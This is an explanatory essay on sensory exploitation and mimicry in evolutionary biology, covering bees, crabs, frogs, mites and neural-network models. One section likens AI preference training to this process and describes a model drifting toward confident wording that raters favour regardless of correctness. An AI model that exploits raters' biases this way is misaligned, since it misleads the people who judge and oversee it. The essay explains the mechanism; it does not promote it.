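# Sensory exploitation: deception built on biases the receiver already has

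## What it means to exploit a receiver's bias

In evolutionary biology, sensory exploitation is the evolution of a signal that works because it triggers a tendency another animal already had. The Australian crab spider *Thomisus spectabilis*, which ambushes bees on white and yellow flowers, is a fairly clear example. People can barely see it there, but it stands out to honeybees, which see ultraviolet, because its body reflects far more ultraviolet light than the petals do. *Mimicry, Camouflage and Perceptual Exploitation* (Font, 2018) reviews experiments in which European honeybees went more readily to flowers with a spider than to flowers without one. This is probably because bees prefer flowers with strongly contrasting markings, a preference that helps them find food, and the spider adds contrast. Settlers brought the honeybee to Australia only in the nineteenth century, so its preference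 did not evolve in response to this spider.

In this account, the spider doesn't need to know anything about bees. Biologists have described similar cases in orchids, fish and fireflies. Something similar can happen when developers train AI systems on human judgements, because training, like natural selection, favours whatever gets the response.

### Terms

The *sender* is whoever produces a signal, whether or not it understands the signal's effect, and the *receiver* is whoever perceives the signal and acts on it. Here the spider is the sender and the bee is the receiver. A *signal* is a feature, behaviour or output that affects a receiver and that selection or training has favoured because of that effect. Biologists distinguish signals from *cues*, which inform others only by accident. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders by vibrating their webs. Some of their vibrations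 imitate a cue, the struggles of a trapped fly, and one species, *Portia fimbriata*, also imitates a signal, the vibrations of a courting male.

*Portia* produces a signal either way under the definition just given. A stricter definition, currently used in the field, adds that the receiver's response must also have evolved for that signal. Font doubts that responses to an imitated cue always meet this condition, because they may come from general properties of the senses. The stricter definition would exclude much exploitation from the study of signals, which seems to do more harm than good.

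A receiver has a *pre-existing bias* if it already tended to respond to certain stimuli before the sender's signal appeared. *Sensory exploitation* is the evolution or training of a signal that works because it triggers such a bias. A *sensory trap* is sensory exploitation in which the signal triggers a response that serves another purpose, such as feeding or hiding.

This nesting roughly follows the biologists John Endler and Alexandra Basolo, who in 1998 reviewed eight overlapping labels in the literature on courtship. They treated pre-existing bias as the general class, with sensory exploitation and sensory traps inside it. They used "sensory exploitation" mainly to mean that male traits change to suit the female's sense organs, and "sensory trap" to mean that a male co-opts a response from an unrelated part of her life. Font notes that most later authors apply "sensory exploitation" to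 the whole class. The wide sense is more useful when the receiver is a person comparing two paragraphs, because the biases involved are mostly not in the sense organs.

Endler and Basolo also listed where biases come from. Some are left over from a function the species has lost, and some are by-products of how the body is built. Others serve a function outside courtship, and sensory traps depend mainly on these. A bias may also serve courtship itself and be so basic to the nervous system that it influences which signals evolve next. A mutation may also produce a useless bias that selection never removes.

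### From manipulation to the sensory trap

For much of the twentieth century, researchers in animal behaviour pictured a signal as a key that unlocks the receiver's response, to the benefit of both animals. From the 1970s, most of the field came to describe signals as carriers of information. In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs objected that sender and receiver often have conflicting interests, and that selection on the sender favours whatever makes the receiver act to the sender's advantage. They suggested that biologists would probably do better to drop the idea of information transfer. Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010), in *Redefining animal signaling*, think that Dawkins and Krebs never quite dropped it themselves, and propose defining signalling by its influence on the receiver instead.

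In Hurd's summary of Krebs and Dawkins's argument, exaggerated signals act on receivers almost hypnotically, receivers evolve "sales resistance", and the two sides escalate. In *Animal signals*, Krebs and Dawkins (1984) added an explanation of where the vulnerability comes from. By "mind-reading" they meant one animal's ability to predict what another will do next. A receiver whose senses are tuned to reading a sender gives that sender a way to manipulate it through those senses. They considered mind-reading a common prerequisite, but "not a necessary prerequisite for the evolution of manipulation". A flower can manipulate a bee, for example, even though the bee isn't predicting another animal's behaviour.

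This explained why selection would favour manipulation, but explained less about which manipulations would work. In a 1984 chapter on insect communication, Mary Jane West-Eberhard partly answered that question with the idea of the sensory trap, in which a courtship signal draws on a response that evolved for something else.

Michael Ryan developed the idea of sensory exploitation in 1990, proposing that the preference evolves before the signal. Rival theories of mate choice predict other orders. If females choose males whose ornaments indicate good genes, the ornament should come first. If ornament and preference intensify each other, they should evolve together. Biologists can in principle distinguish these orders by tracing both traits on a family tree of species, although Endler and Basolo warned that uneven rates of evolution can make the pattern impossible to read.

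The best-known trap of this period is a pile of mud. Males of the fiddler crab *Uca beebei*, which John Christy studied, sometimes build a pillar at the mouth of their burrow. A female looking for a mate crosses open ground from burrow to burrow, where predators can catch her. Crabs in the open tend to head for upright objects, such as the aerial roots of mangroves, and hide behind them. A pillar apparently draws the same response. The female ends up close to the male's burrow, where she can spend longer assessing him at less risk, and the two are more likely to mate. (Claw waving still counts for more in her choice than the pillar does.)

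Christy concluded from such cases in 1995 that biologists cannot assume females respond to a courtship signal because the response once got their ancestors better mates. The response may exist because it kept those ancestors alive. A trap also need not harm the receiver, since the female crab is probably safer beside the pillar than away from it.

### Where exploitation ends and mimicry begins

A mud pillar stands in for a mangrove root well enough to work. Whether that makes it an imitation of a root depends on what one means by mimicry, and biologists disagree. In the sense used here, *mimicry* is deception that works because the receiver mistakes the mimic for a particular *original*. (Biologists call the original the "model".)

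Schaefer and Ruxton (2009), in *Deception in plants*, distinguished flowers that deceive by imitation from those that exploit animals' perceptual biases, and argued that exploitation evolves under fewer constraints. Ruxton and Schaefer (2011), in *Alternative explanations for apparent mimicry*, explained that a mimic must resemble a specific original closely enough, and occur in the same place and season, for animals to confuse the two. Exploitation only requires animals to generalise. For example, an insect that has found nectar in flowers with one scent will try flowers with similar scents.

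Ruxton and Schaefer's main example was the pitcher plant *Nepenthes rafflesiana*, whose insect-catching pitchers give off compounds that flowers also produce. Other researchers had called this floral mimicry, but Ruxton and Schaefer pointed out that the pitchers do offer nectar. Flowers and pitchers may have evolved the same compounds independently because the compounds attract nectar-seeking insects. Ruxton and Schaefer also found no evidence that mimicry plays any part in how plants catch animals.

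Orchids that offer pollinators no reward give the same view some support. *Convergent evolution of floral signals underlies the success of Neotropical orchids* describes species that match no single neighbour. Most of them have the flower colour that is most common overall, which is shared by 33 per cent of the species flowering alongside them at 23 sites. According to surveys in the Mediterranean and the Caribbean, this kind of deception is more common than imitation of one species. The colour match alone is weak evidence, though, because a plant could easily share a colour with a third of its neighbours for reasons unrelated to deception.

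Font distinguishes mimicry from sensory exploitation by the receiver's error. Mimicry requires a resemblance that selection favours because the receiver misidentifies the mimic. In ordinary exploitation, the receiver misidentifies nothing and selection doesn't favour resemblance to anything; the bias alone determines which design works best. Font makes an exception for sensory traps, where the signal does resemble something the receiver responds to elsewhere. On this account, the error need not harm the receiver, so a female crab that treats a pillar as a root is deceived even if she gains by it. Dalziell and Welbergen, in *Mimicry for all modalities* (2016), had already dropped misidentification as a formal requirement. For them it is enough that the receiver perceives the similarity and, as a result, confers a benefit on the mimic.

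Font also takes up Schaefer and Ruxton's suggestion that some mimicry may begin as exploitation. Many snakes wriggle the tip of the tail to attract lizards, which readily approach small wriggling objects. At first, a lizard need not mistake the tail for an insect. If lizards become more discriminating, snakes with more prey-like tails will catch more of them, and tails will evolve to look more like prey. This process might eventually produce a tail like that of the spider-tailed viper of Iran, which ends in a knob with long, drooping scales like legs. The viper moves its tail so that it looks passably like a spider, and appears to catch mainly birds this way.

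This history is conjecture, and observers have recorded few encounters between this viper and its prey. It also fits poorly with Font's definitions. Font counts traps as mimicry because the receiver makes a mistake, but calls the early tail-wriggling a trap even though the lizard has made no mistake.

To tell sensory exploitation from mimicry, it is more useful to ask whether the response depends on the receiver having met the original than to rely on definitions. *When is resemblance mimicry?* (de Jager and Anderson, 2019) includes a version of this test in its three conditions for mimicry: researchers must characterise the original, identify a receiver that has a percept of it, and show that this receiver exerts selection on the mimic. A bias towards contrast or movement does not involve a percept of an original.

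*A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (Rubin and Kawahara, 2023) describes experiments that show how the test works. In one, researchers offered twig-like caterpillars to domestic chicks on a blank background, where the caterpillars could not blend in. Chicks with experience of twigs approached the caterpillars more slowly and handled them more cautiously than chicks without it. In another, ghost mantises, which resemble dead leaves, had more success catching crickets that had already encountered dead leaves and found them harmless. In both experiments, experience of the original made the deception work better, as expected if the deception relies on mimicry rather than a general bias.

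Chittka and Osorio (2007), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry?*, make a similar argument about predators that avoid striped insects. Inborn aversions to stripes exist, but they are typically weak and learning easily overrides them, so explaining the avoidance requires considering the predator's experience.

Raising an animal without exposure to the original can show whether a signal imitates that original only if the animal's response is learned. A male insect may respond to the scent of its own species' females before it has met one, but a flower with the same scent can still reasonably be called a mimic. The male has this response because males in the species' past that responded to females left more offspring. When a response is inborn, researchers have to find out what it evolved for.

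Even then, some animals are hard to place, such as the juvenile orchid mantis, which attracts pollinating insects and eats them. O'Hanlon (2014), in *The roles of colour and shape in pollinator deception*, suggests that such a predator may need only conspicuous features that exploit its prey's biases, not an accurate resemblance to any flower. *Deceptive pollinator lures benefit from physical and perceptual proximity to flowers* cites O'Hanlon's work but describes the mantis as something pollinators misclassify as a flower. Pollinators sometimes inspect the mantis more often than they inspect real flowers nearby. This slightly favours exploitation, because a lure that relied solely on being mistaken for a flower should do only about as well as a flower.

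### How selection fits a signal to a bias

A signal can evolve to fit a receiver closely even if the sender has no representation of that receiver. This requires that senders vary, that their differences are inherited, and that receivers respond differently to different variants.

Suppose a deceptive flower comes in three equally common shades, and offspring inherit their parent's shade. Bees visit the shades with more contrast somewhat more often, so plants leave 10, 12 or 14 offspring each, from the least contrast to the most. The shade with the most contrast grows from 33 to 39 per cent of the population after one generation, and to 80 per cent after ten. If a mutation then produces a shade with still more contrast, that shade spreads in the same way. The change stops when extra contrast brings no extra visits, or when its harm to the plant outweighs the benefit of those visits, for instance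 because it also attracts animals that eat the plant.

The bees' preference shapes the flowers only because plants that match it better leave more descendants. The plants have no internal model of a bee and don't try out shades to see what works. If bees respond most strongly to more contrast than any honest flower has, selection can push the signal beyond the natural range, towards what biologists call a supernormal stimulus. Chance also matters, and Endler and Basolo noted that the same bias can favour different traits in different lineages.

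Schaefer and Ruxton call exploitation less constrained than mimicry, while Rubin and Kawahara suggest that traits which exploit perceptual shortcuts are more closely tailored to a particular receiver than faithful copies are. Both can be right, because a signal without an original doesn't have to resemble anything, and its success therefore depends entirely on the receiver's response.

### The same process in preference training

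Developers of AI models use a broadly similar procedure. An AI model produces two or more outputs for the same prompt, and people called *raters* say which is better. The developers use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts raters' preferences as a score. The AI model then produces many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the AI model's internal settings to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. (Some methods skip the reward model and update directly on the raters' choices.) The AI model is the sender, and its outputs are the signals. The receivers are the rater and the reward model, which stands in for the rater through most of the process. If raters tend to prefer a confident tone whether or not the answer is correct, that tendency is a pre-existing bias, and the update will strengthen confident wording along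 with whatever real quality the raters noticed. The reward model learns such biases from the raters' choices and adds errors of its own. Unlike natural selection, the update adjusts one model instead of sorting among many individuals. That model, unlike a flower, may already contain a good deal of information about the people who judge it.

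## Why receivers can be fooled

Senders can exploit receivers because selection rarely produces an animal that responds only to the right target, such as a bee that responds only to flowers with nectar or a male wasp that responds only to real females. Selection acts only on responses to things that animals encounter, reducing one kind of mistake increases another, and a bias often persists because it is useful in another context.

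### Responses that selection never shaped

Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot near the tip. Around 1950 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, and his colleague Albert Perdeck offered chicks various dummies. A thin red rod with three white bands drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described oystercatchers that tried to incubate a giant dummy egg instead of a normal-sized one. Artificial or exaggerated objects that draw a stronger response than the natural one are called supernormal stimuli.

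The chicks' ancestors needed a rule for telling bills from the other things around a nest, and many rules do that equally well. Pecking at anything long, thin and red leads to the same responses as much stricter rules for nearly everything a chick normally sees. The responses would differ for a banded rod, but the ancestors never encountered one, so no chick went hungry for following the looser rule.

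This explains why responses to new stimuli are uncontrolled, but not why they so often favour exaggeration. Part of the reason may be that animals learn what to ignore as well as what to approach. In 1959 the psychologist Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, and gave them nothing for pecking at a slightly longer wavelength. When later tested on a range of colours, the pigeons pecked most at about 540 nanometres, which was further from the unrewarded wavelength than the light they had been rewarded for pecking. Psychologists call this *peak shift*.

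In 1993 the zoologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak argued that recognition systems produce such preferences almost inevitably. They used a small neural network to stand in for the vision of a female bird. Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, describes a grid of 36 light receptors feeding ten intermediate units, which feed one output unit. A positive output counts as accepting a male. Enquist and Arak trained the networks to accept a crude bird shape with a long tail, which represented the female's own species, and to reject a bird with a short tail and a set of random patterns. After training, the networks responded even more strongly to a tail longer than any they had been trained on, although nothing in the training had rewarded this. If real females respond the same way, a male with a longer tail would have an advantage as soon as he appeared.

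Masashi Kamo, Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa tried and failed to reproduce the result in 1998. They used the same architecture and bird shapes, and evolved a population of 20 networks for 10,000 generations. In each generation, every network processed 150 images, gaining a point for accepting the right species and losing one for accepting anything else. The ten best networks were each copied twice, with small random changes to the connections. By the end, the networks accepted the correct bird 98 per cent of the time and the short-tailed bird 3 per cent. They also often accepted a bird with an even longer tail, but reliably less often than the correct one. Kamo concluded that the original result was wrong, perhaps because Enquist and Arak had stopped training too early or chosen unsuitable random patterns.

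That verdict seems too strong. Kamo explains the new result by adding two curves, a hump of acceptance centred on the correct tail and a dip centred on the wrong one. But if both curves are smooth, their sum should peak slightly beyond the correct tail, because the dip is still fading where the hump levels off. The networks already accepted 98 per cent of correct birds, so a small shift would be hard to detect. The replication also depended on careful training. When Kamo and colleagues replaced the 20 fixed random patterns with new ones in every generation, the networks still accepted the wrong species about 20 per cent of the time and random patterns about 60 per cent of the time. An animal's surroundings are probably more like the changing patterns than the fixed ones. This doesn't re-establish the preference for long tails, but it suggests that real receivers are unlikely to be trained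 so thoroughly.

Other critics doubted that biologists could learn much about animals from such small networks. Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, argued that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals do not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal stimuli in animals. They thought more sophisticated networks were useful for understanding perception, but that one-dimensional models with a handful of units were not.

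Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, tested a later claim by Enquist and Arak that a network that must recognise a pattern from many angles will come to favour symmetrical patterns. They repeated the simulation 20 times, and symmetrical signals did evolve. But Enquist and Arak had rotated the patterns only in quarter turns. When Bullock and Cliff used steps of 22.5 degrees, which is closer to how animals see objects, the signals evolved towards a single bold colour. Even signals that started out perfectly symmetrical lost their structure. The original simulation also used mirror images, which Enquist defended by pointing out that an animal may see first one side of a thin fish and then the other. Adding mirror images to the finer rotations made no significant difference.

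Enquist and Arak were right that training leaves preferences nobody selected, but the direction of those preferences depends on what the receiver had to tell apart, and it need not be towards longer tails or greater symmetry. Kamo seems to have moved some way towards this view. In the thesis, signals became more exaggerated when each network learned during its own lifetime than when it inherited its connections. *The evolution of signal form* (Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003), which Kamo wrote with Enquist after criticising his work, then argued that biases in receivers can favour costly, exaggerated signals. It also argued that faster learning by receivers could not do so by itself, unless senders are related or the same sender and receiver meet repeatedly.

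### Finding a bias with a single number

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding* (2019), Ponce, Xiao and colleagues looked for such preferences more directly, in the brains of macaque monkeys. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex, where many neurons respond to complex things such as faces, bodies or places.

Their images came from a generator, a neural network that had learned the general statistics of natural images from more than a million photographs. It turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each experiment began with 40 greyish random textures. The monkey looked at a fixed point while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the researchers counted how often the neuron fired shortly afterwards. An algorithm kept the ten lists whose pictures made the neuron fire most and made 30 new lists by recombining and randomly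 altering the better ones. The cycle repeated for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

In 45 of 46 experiments, across six monkeys, the neurons' responses to the synthetic pictures changed significantly over the generations, and on average they rose a good deal. Ponce and colleagues then compared the strongest response to a synthetic picture with the strongest response to a natural one. The two differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and in 24 of those the synthetic picture drew the stronger response. At one recording site where natural pictures drew slightly stronger responses, the most effective ones showed a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown, whom the monkeys saw every day.

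Most of the winning pictures were not lifelike. Among 2,550 natural pictures, one neuron responded most strongly to the heads and torsos of monkeys. In three separate runs guided by that neuron's responses, the algorithm produced a brown object topped by a smaller pinkish patch with dark spots. A person can see a resemblance to a monkey, but no one would mistake the image for a photograph of one. Ponce and colleagues suggest that such neurons are tuned along directions that extend beyond anything the animal would normally encounter, which is roughly what we would expect from Tinbergen's rod.

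The algorithm used very little information, which matters for the theory of deception. It had no information about the neuron's connections or function, and received only one number per picture, which it used to decide which pictures to vary next. A full-length experiment tried about 7,500 different pictures, a tiny fraction of what the generator could produce. The method also worked on artificial neurons. For most of those tested, it found pictures that produced a stronger response than any of the more than 1.4 million photographs in a standard collection. A process that keeps whatever raises a single number, such as a count of bees' visits or a rater's score, can find a bias in the same way.

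The comparison has limits. The generator was already restricted to pictures with roughly natural statistics, so the search was far easier than it would be with random dots. In 21 of the 46 experiments, the best synthetic and natural pictures did not differ significantly. A neuron's firing is also not a decision by the monkey. The monkey has many other neurons, so a picture that makes one of them fire strongly may well not fool it. The team did raise the average response of whole arrays of up to 32 recording sites, which goes part of the way from one neuron to a whole animal.

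### The price of caution

A receiver could protect itself from unfamiliar stimuli by responding only to signals it is very sure of. But it would also reject many genuine signals, so whether this is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the receiver.

Suppose a receiver meets a signal that is genuine with probability *p*. If it responds and the signal is genuine, it gains *B*. If it responds and the signal is false, it loses *C*. If it ignores the signal, it gains and loses nothing. The average result of responding is then *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and the receiver does better to respond whenever this is above zero:

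*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

Suppose *B* = 1 and *C* = 0.05. The threshold is then 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05, so the receiver should respond even if only one signal in 20 is genuine. If *C* is 9 instead, the threshold is 0.9, and the receiver should ignore even a signal that is probably genuine if it is less than 90% likely to be so. A male insect that visits a deceptive orchid is closer to the first case, because the mistake does it little harm, while a male firefly that approaches a predator imitating a female is closer to the second, because it may be eaten.

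In some environments, a receiver with a low threshold for responding benefits on average even though most of its responses are mistakes. Suppose it gains 1 unit by responding to a genuine signal and loses 0.05 by responding to a false one. If one signal in ten is genuine and it responds to all of them, it gains an average of 0.1 units per encounter and loses 0.045. Selection or learning can set the threshold without the animal calculating anything.

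Most signals are graded: a scent can be nearly right. Let *x* be what the receiver perceives, and let *q* be the share of all signals that are genuine. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a signal is genuine are *q*/(1 − *q*) multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often genuine senders produce *x* divided by how often deceivers do. The rule then becomes:

respond when (likelihood of *x* if genuine)/(likelihood of *x* if false) > (*C*/*B*) × (1 − *q*)/*q*

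The right-hand side falls when deceivers are rare. With *C*/*B* = 9, it is 9 if half the signals are genuine, but only about 0.09 if 99 per cent are. A predator can therefore fool its victims with a rather poor imitation if they seldom meet it.

The rule also shows what happens as a mimic improves. Suppose half of all signals are genuine, and genuine and false signals are normally distributed around different averages, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the share of each kind that the best possible receiver would accept, given the same invented costs as before.

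| Distance between the averages | Cheap mistakes: genuine accepted | Cheap mistakes: false accepted | Costly mistakes: genuine accepted | Costly mistakes: false accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 31% | 78% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 69% | 46% | 2% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 99% | 4% | under 1% |
| 0 (perfect mimicry) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When accepting a mimic does the receiver little harm, it accepts mimics more often as they improve. If the mistake does serious harm, the receiver can avoid better mimics only by also rejecting more genuine partners, until it stops responding altogether.

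An animal looking for a mate can seldom stop responding to signals altogether. Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014), in *Sexual deception*, modelled how a male's choosiness and a mimic's accuracy evolve together. In the model, a male accepts any signal within a certain distance of the average genuine female's, and his success is his chance of a real mating divided by the resources he spends per encounter. A male that rejects every signal has no offspring, even if he spends very little.

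Under a wide range of costs, the model ends with accurate mimics and males that hardly discriminate. Males often become choosier for a while as the mimic improves. Once the mimic is very close to the original, though, males can't reject many mimics without also rejecting many females, and selection makes them less choosy again. Lehtonen and Whitehead describe this as the receivers "giving up". Raising the density of mimics made males choosier along the way but did not change the outcome. A receiver that shows no resistance today may therefore descend from ancestors that resisted.

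The outcome changes if producing the mimicry greatly lowers the mimic's fitness. When both sides lose a lot of fitness, mimicry disappears. But if the mimic also has few alternatives to deception, moderately good mimicry and moderately choosy males can persist together. Lehtonen and Whitehead think low resource needs help explain why so much sexual deception is chemical, since a plant may need only a slight change to compounds it already makes.

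Their treatment of predators is less convincing. In the model, a male that responds to a false signal loses at most the equivalent of one real mating, but a male that gets eaten loses all his future matings. The model therefore probably overstates the appeal of giving up when a mistake can be fatal. It also holds the female's signal fixed, although Lehtonen and Whitehead note that females and males might both escape if the genuine signal and the males' preference changed together.

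### Biases that are useful elsewhere

Endler and Basolo noted that some biases persist because they serve a function outside courtship. *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* calls these *adaptive sensory biases*. It uses *hidden preferences* for biases that are mere by-products of an animal's physiology. A response to food is an adaptive bias, while the networks' preference for long tails, if it was real, would be a hidden preference.

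Cockroaches are a good example of the adaptive kind. Around the time a female becomes ready to mate, her eggs are maturing and she needs a lot of food, so she accepts sugars even at low concentrations. The male offers her a secretion from a gland on his back. It contains maltose and related sugars, along with fatty compounds that strengthen her response to them. *Nutritional condition affects tergal gland secretion and courtship success of male cockroaches* interprets the secretion as a sensory trap that exploits her need to feed. Under the threshold rule, her threshold for sugar is low because missing a meal would be harmful at this stage. She could resist the male by becoming less sensitive to sugar, but she would then risk eating less while her eggs are maturing.

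In a 2006 paper on sensory exploitation and sexual conflict, the evolutionary biologist Göran Arnqvist argued that this sort of trade-off should be common. He thought exploitation often harms the exploited sex at first, and that resisting it is often harmful too because selection constrains how the senses can change. Females should already be mating at roughly the rate that suits them before a new male trait appears, so a trait that makes them respond more will tend to move them away from that rate. Exploitation need not be harmful, though, as the fiddler crab's mud pillar shows.

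If responding leaves females worse off, they may evolve to respond less, which favours males with a stronger signal, which in turn favours more resistance. Brett Holland and William Rice proposed this cycle in 1998 and named it *chase-away* selection, and *Chase-Away Sexual Selection in Crickets* summarises it. It explains exaggerated signals differently from Enquist and Arak's simulation, in which a longer tail works because the female already prefers it. Under chase-away selection, the male needs a longer tail because females have become harder to stimulate.

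How far the cycle goes depends on what else females use their senses for. In a mathematical model, Rowe, Cameron and Day (2005) found that arms races are more likely when natural selection on the female's sensory system is strong, and that females sometimes end up considerably worse off. Strong selection for another function, such as finding food, keeps the sense close to what that function requires, so females can't simply evolve to ignore males. When that selection is weak, females can evolve a different response with little loss of fitness, and lasting harm to the population is unlikely.

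A receiver might escape the trade-off by responding differently in the two settings. For instance, she could keep responding to sugar when she feeds but require some further sign before she mates. To do this, she must be able to tell the settings apart, which a sensory trap makes difficult.

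## Tests of whether the bias came first: water mites, frogs and livebearing fish

A signal can closely match a receiver's bias whichever of the two came first. Female frogs that like low-pitched calls may have liked them before any male made one, or they may have come to like them because males with low calls were better mates. A biologist who explains a courtship signal by sensory exploitation therefore needs evidence about the order of events, most of which happened in animals that died out long ago.

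### Evidence about the order of events

The most direct evidence that the bias came first is that females of a related species respond to the signal even though their own males don't produce it. Their response can't have evolved because of their own males' signal, unless males of their species once had the signal and lost it. A family tree of the species helps researchers judge how likely such a loss is.

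Suppose that species A and B are each other's closest relatives and C is a more distant one. Females of all three prefer yellow tails, but only the males of A have them. In the simplest history, the preference appeared in an ancestor of all three species and yellow tails appeared later in A, which requires two changes. If yellow tails were as old as the preference, B and C must each have lost them, which brings the total to four changes. If only the females of A preferred yellow tails, both changes would fall on the branch leading to A, and the tree would not show which came first.

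Biologists call this preference for the history with the fewest changes *parsimony*. It can give the wrong answer when a trait changes more easily in one direction than the other, and a burdensome ornament may well be easier to lose than to gain.

Researchers also look for another use for the response, such as finding food, which would explain why the bias existed before the signal did. Alexandra Basolo, who studied the long tails of swordtail fish, set out stricter criteria in the 1990s. The species must have the trait, and females must use it in choosing mates. The species' ancestors must have had the preference but lacked the trait, or had only a primitive form of it. Finally, some bias in the senses or brain must specifically predict the direction of the preference. Without this last condition, a researcher could call almost any preference a bias after the fact.

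### Water mites that court like prey

The freshwater mite *Neumania papillator* waits with its front legs raised and grabs at copepods, which are tiny crustaceans, when it feels their vibrations in the water. A courting male trembles his legs near a female at frequencies within the range copepods produce. She often turns and clutches him as she would clutch prey, and he then deposits packets of sperm for her to pick up.

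In 1991 the zoologist Heather Proctor tested whether the female's response was a feeding response. If it was, hungry females should respond more. Unfed females did turn towards males and clutch them more often than fed females. But hunger might make a mite readier to react to any disturbance, so the case also depends on the match in frequency and the prey-like clutch. None of this evidence shows when the response evolved.

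To test which came first, Proctor, in *Sensory exploitation and the evolution of male mating behaviour*, used 28 features of anatomy and behaviour to build a family tree of *N. papillator*, nine other species in its family and three species from outside it. Proctor then marked on the tree how each species hunts and courts. The ambush posture appears either before courtship trembling or on the same branch, depending on how one reconstructs the gains and losses of trembling. The tree is therefore compatible with sensory exploitation but doesn't establish the order.

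It also uses the hunting posture as a stand-in for the bias. A more direct test would present trembling males to females of ambushing species whose own males don't tremble. Still, the mites are probably the most convincing of the three cases, because an animal that hunts by vibration needs to respond to it whether or not males exploit that response. The males' trembling is also a fairly clear sensory trap, since the female apparently mistakes the male for food.

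### The túngara frog's chuck

Male túngara frogs (*Engystomops pustulosus*) call from puddles in tropical forest. *Environmental conditions limit attractiveness of a complex sexual signal* describes a call that always begins with a whine of about 0.4 seconds, falling from roughly 900 to 400 hertz. A male can follow the whine with one or more "chucks", which are much shorter and higher-pitched. He usually adds them when he hears a rival or meets a fertile female. Females strongly prefer calls with chucks.

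In 1990 Michael Ryan, James Fox, Walter Wilczynski and Stanley Rand offered an explanation based on the frog's inner ear, which has one organ for low frequencies and another for high ones. The whine mainly stimulates the low-frequency organ, and the chuck stimulates the high-frequency one. In túngara females, the high-frequency organ is most sensitive at about 2.1 kilohertz, a little below the pitch of an average chuck. Lower chucks should therefore stimulate it more, and females do prefer the lower chucks that larger males make. The team found similar tuning in *E. coloradorum*, a related frog from Ecuador whose males make no chucks, and concluded that the tuning is older than the chuck.

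The túngara frog's closest relative is *E. petersi*, not *E. coloradorum*. Ryan told Sridhar (2017, *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*) that *E. petersi* was unsuitable for the comparison because some of its populations reportedly made complex calls too, so nobody knew whether the common ancestor had made them.

Ryan and Rand reported in 1993 that when they added three túngara chucks to the call of *E. coloradorum* males, *E. coloradorum* females preferred the altered call. Similar ears alone would not have shown this preference. The frogs became one of the most widely cited examples of sensory exploitation.

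In *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, Ron (2008) tested females from the same population and got a different result. Each female waited under a funnel between two speakers. One played her own species' call, and the other played the same call with one túngara chuck added. After three minutes Ron lifted the funnel and noted which speaker she came within 10 centimetres of. Ron ran the test on three species without chucks and combined the results with those of similar experiments on other frogs.

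| Frog | Do males make chucks? | Females choosing the call with a chuck |
|---|---|---|
| Túngara frog | Yes | 3,135 of 3,662 (86%) |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| *E. coloradorum* | No | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| *Physalaemus enesefae* | No | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| An unnamed *Engystomops* species | No | 6 of 19 (32%) |
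| *E. randi* | No | 5 of 19 (26%) |

(Ron's paper gives the túngara share as 95 per cent, but its own counts make it 86.)

Only the frogs whose males make chucks showed a clear preference for them. Ron's reconstruction of the preference's history on a family tree indicated that the common ancestor of the genus lacked it. Chucks and the preference for them also tended to evolve together, which fits the rival theories of mate choice.

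Ron suspected that the earlier result came from using three chucks. One chuck adds 29 per cent to the energy of an *E. coloradorum* call, while three nearly double it, and frogs generally prefer more energetic calls. This explanation is plausible, but a preference for energetic calls would itself be a pre-existing bias, just a much less specific one. Energy probably doesn't explain the túngara female's preference for chucks, because one chuck adds only 7 per cent to the energy of a túngara male's call.

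Ron considered the lack of support for the original account unequivocal, which seems too strong because the samples were small. With 20 females, at least 15 must choose the same call for the result to be statistically significant. Such a test would detect a preference as strong as the túngara frog's about 95 per cent of the time, but a 65 per cent preference only about a quarter of the time. In the two populations of *E. petersi* without chucks, 26 of 40 females (65 per cent) chose the chuck.

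About half the species in the genus had also not been tested for the preference. When Ron assigned preferences to the untested frogs at random, the state of the common ancestor became ambiguous in all 20 runs. Within the branch that contains the túngara frog and *E. petersi*, even the main analysis left it unclear whether the ancestor had the preference, the chuck, both or neither, so the preference may have come first there.

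The explanation based on the ear also has problems. If more stimulation made a call more attractive, *E. randi* females should not have favoured the call without a chuck, but 14 of 19 did. *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* reports a test in túngara frogs that measured the activity of a gene that becomes more active when neurons respond. None of the eleven brain regions examined showed more of this activity after a whine with a chuck than after a whine alone. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because half an hour of calls may have pushed activity to its maximum in both cases. But females also respond to an artificial chuck that contains only low frequencies, which is hard to explain if the chuck's effect depends entirely on the high-frequency organ.

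Ryan said in the 2016 interview that the main findings still held, and mentioned a review of a couple of hundred studies that support sensory bias and related ideas. Those studies support the general theory but don't show how this particular call evolved. Ryan also said that females liked many of the artificial sounds he added to the whine. This shows that female túngara frogs have broad tastes, but not that the tastes are old, since females that evolved to like chucks might like similar sounds too.

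Some papers still give the original account. *Development of Communication Behaviour*, a 2012 review, repeats the finding that females of a related species prefer added chucks. Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, describe a preference for complex calls as common across the genus, but Ron's counts contradict this. There is no good evidence that the preference goes back to the ancestor of the whole genus, and its age within the túngara frog's own branch is unknown.

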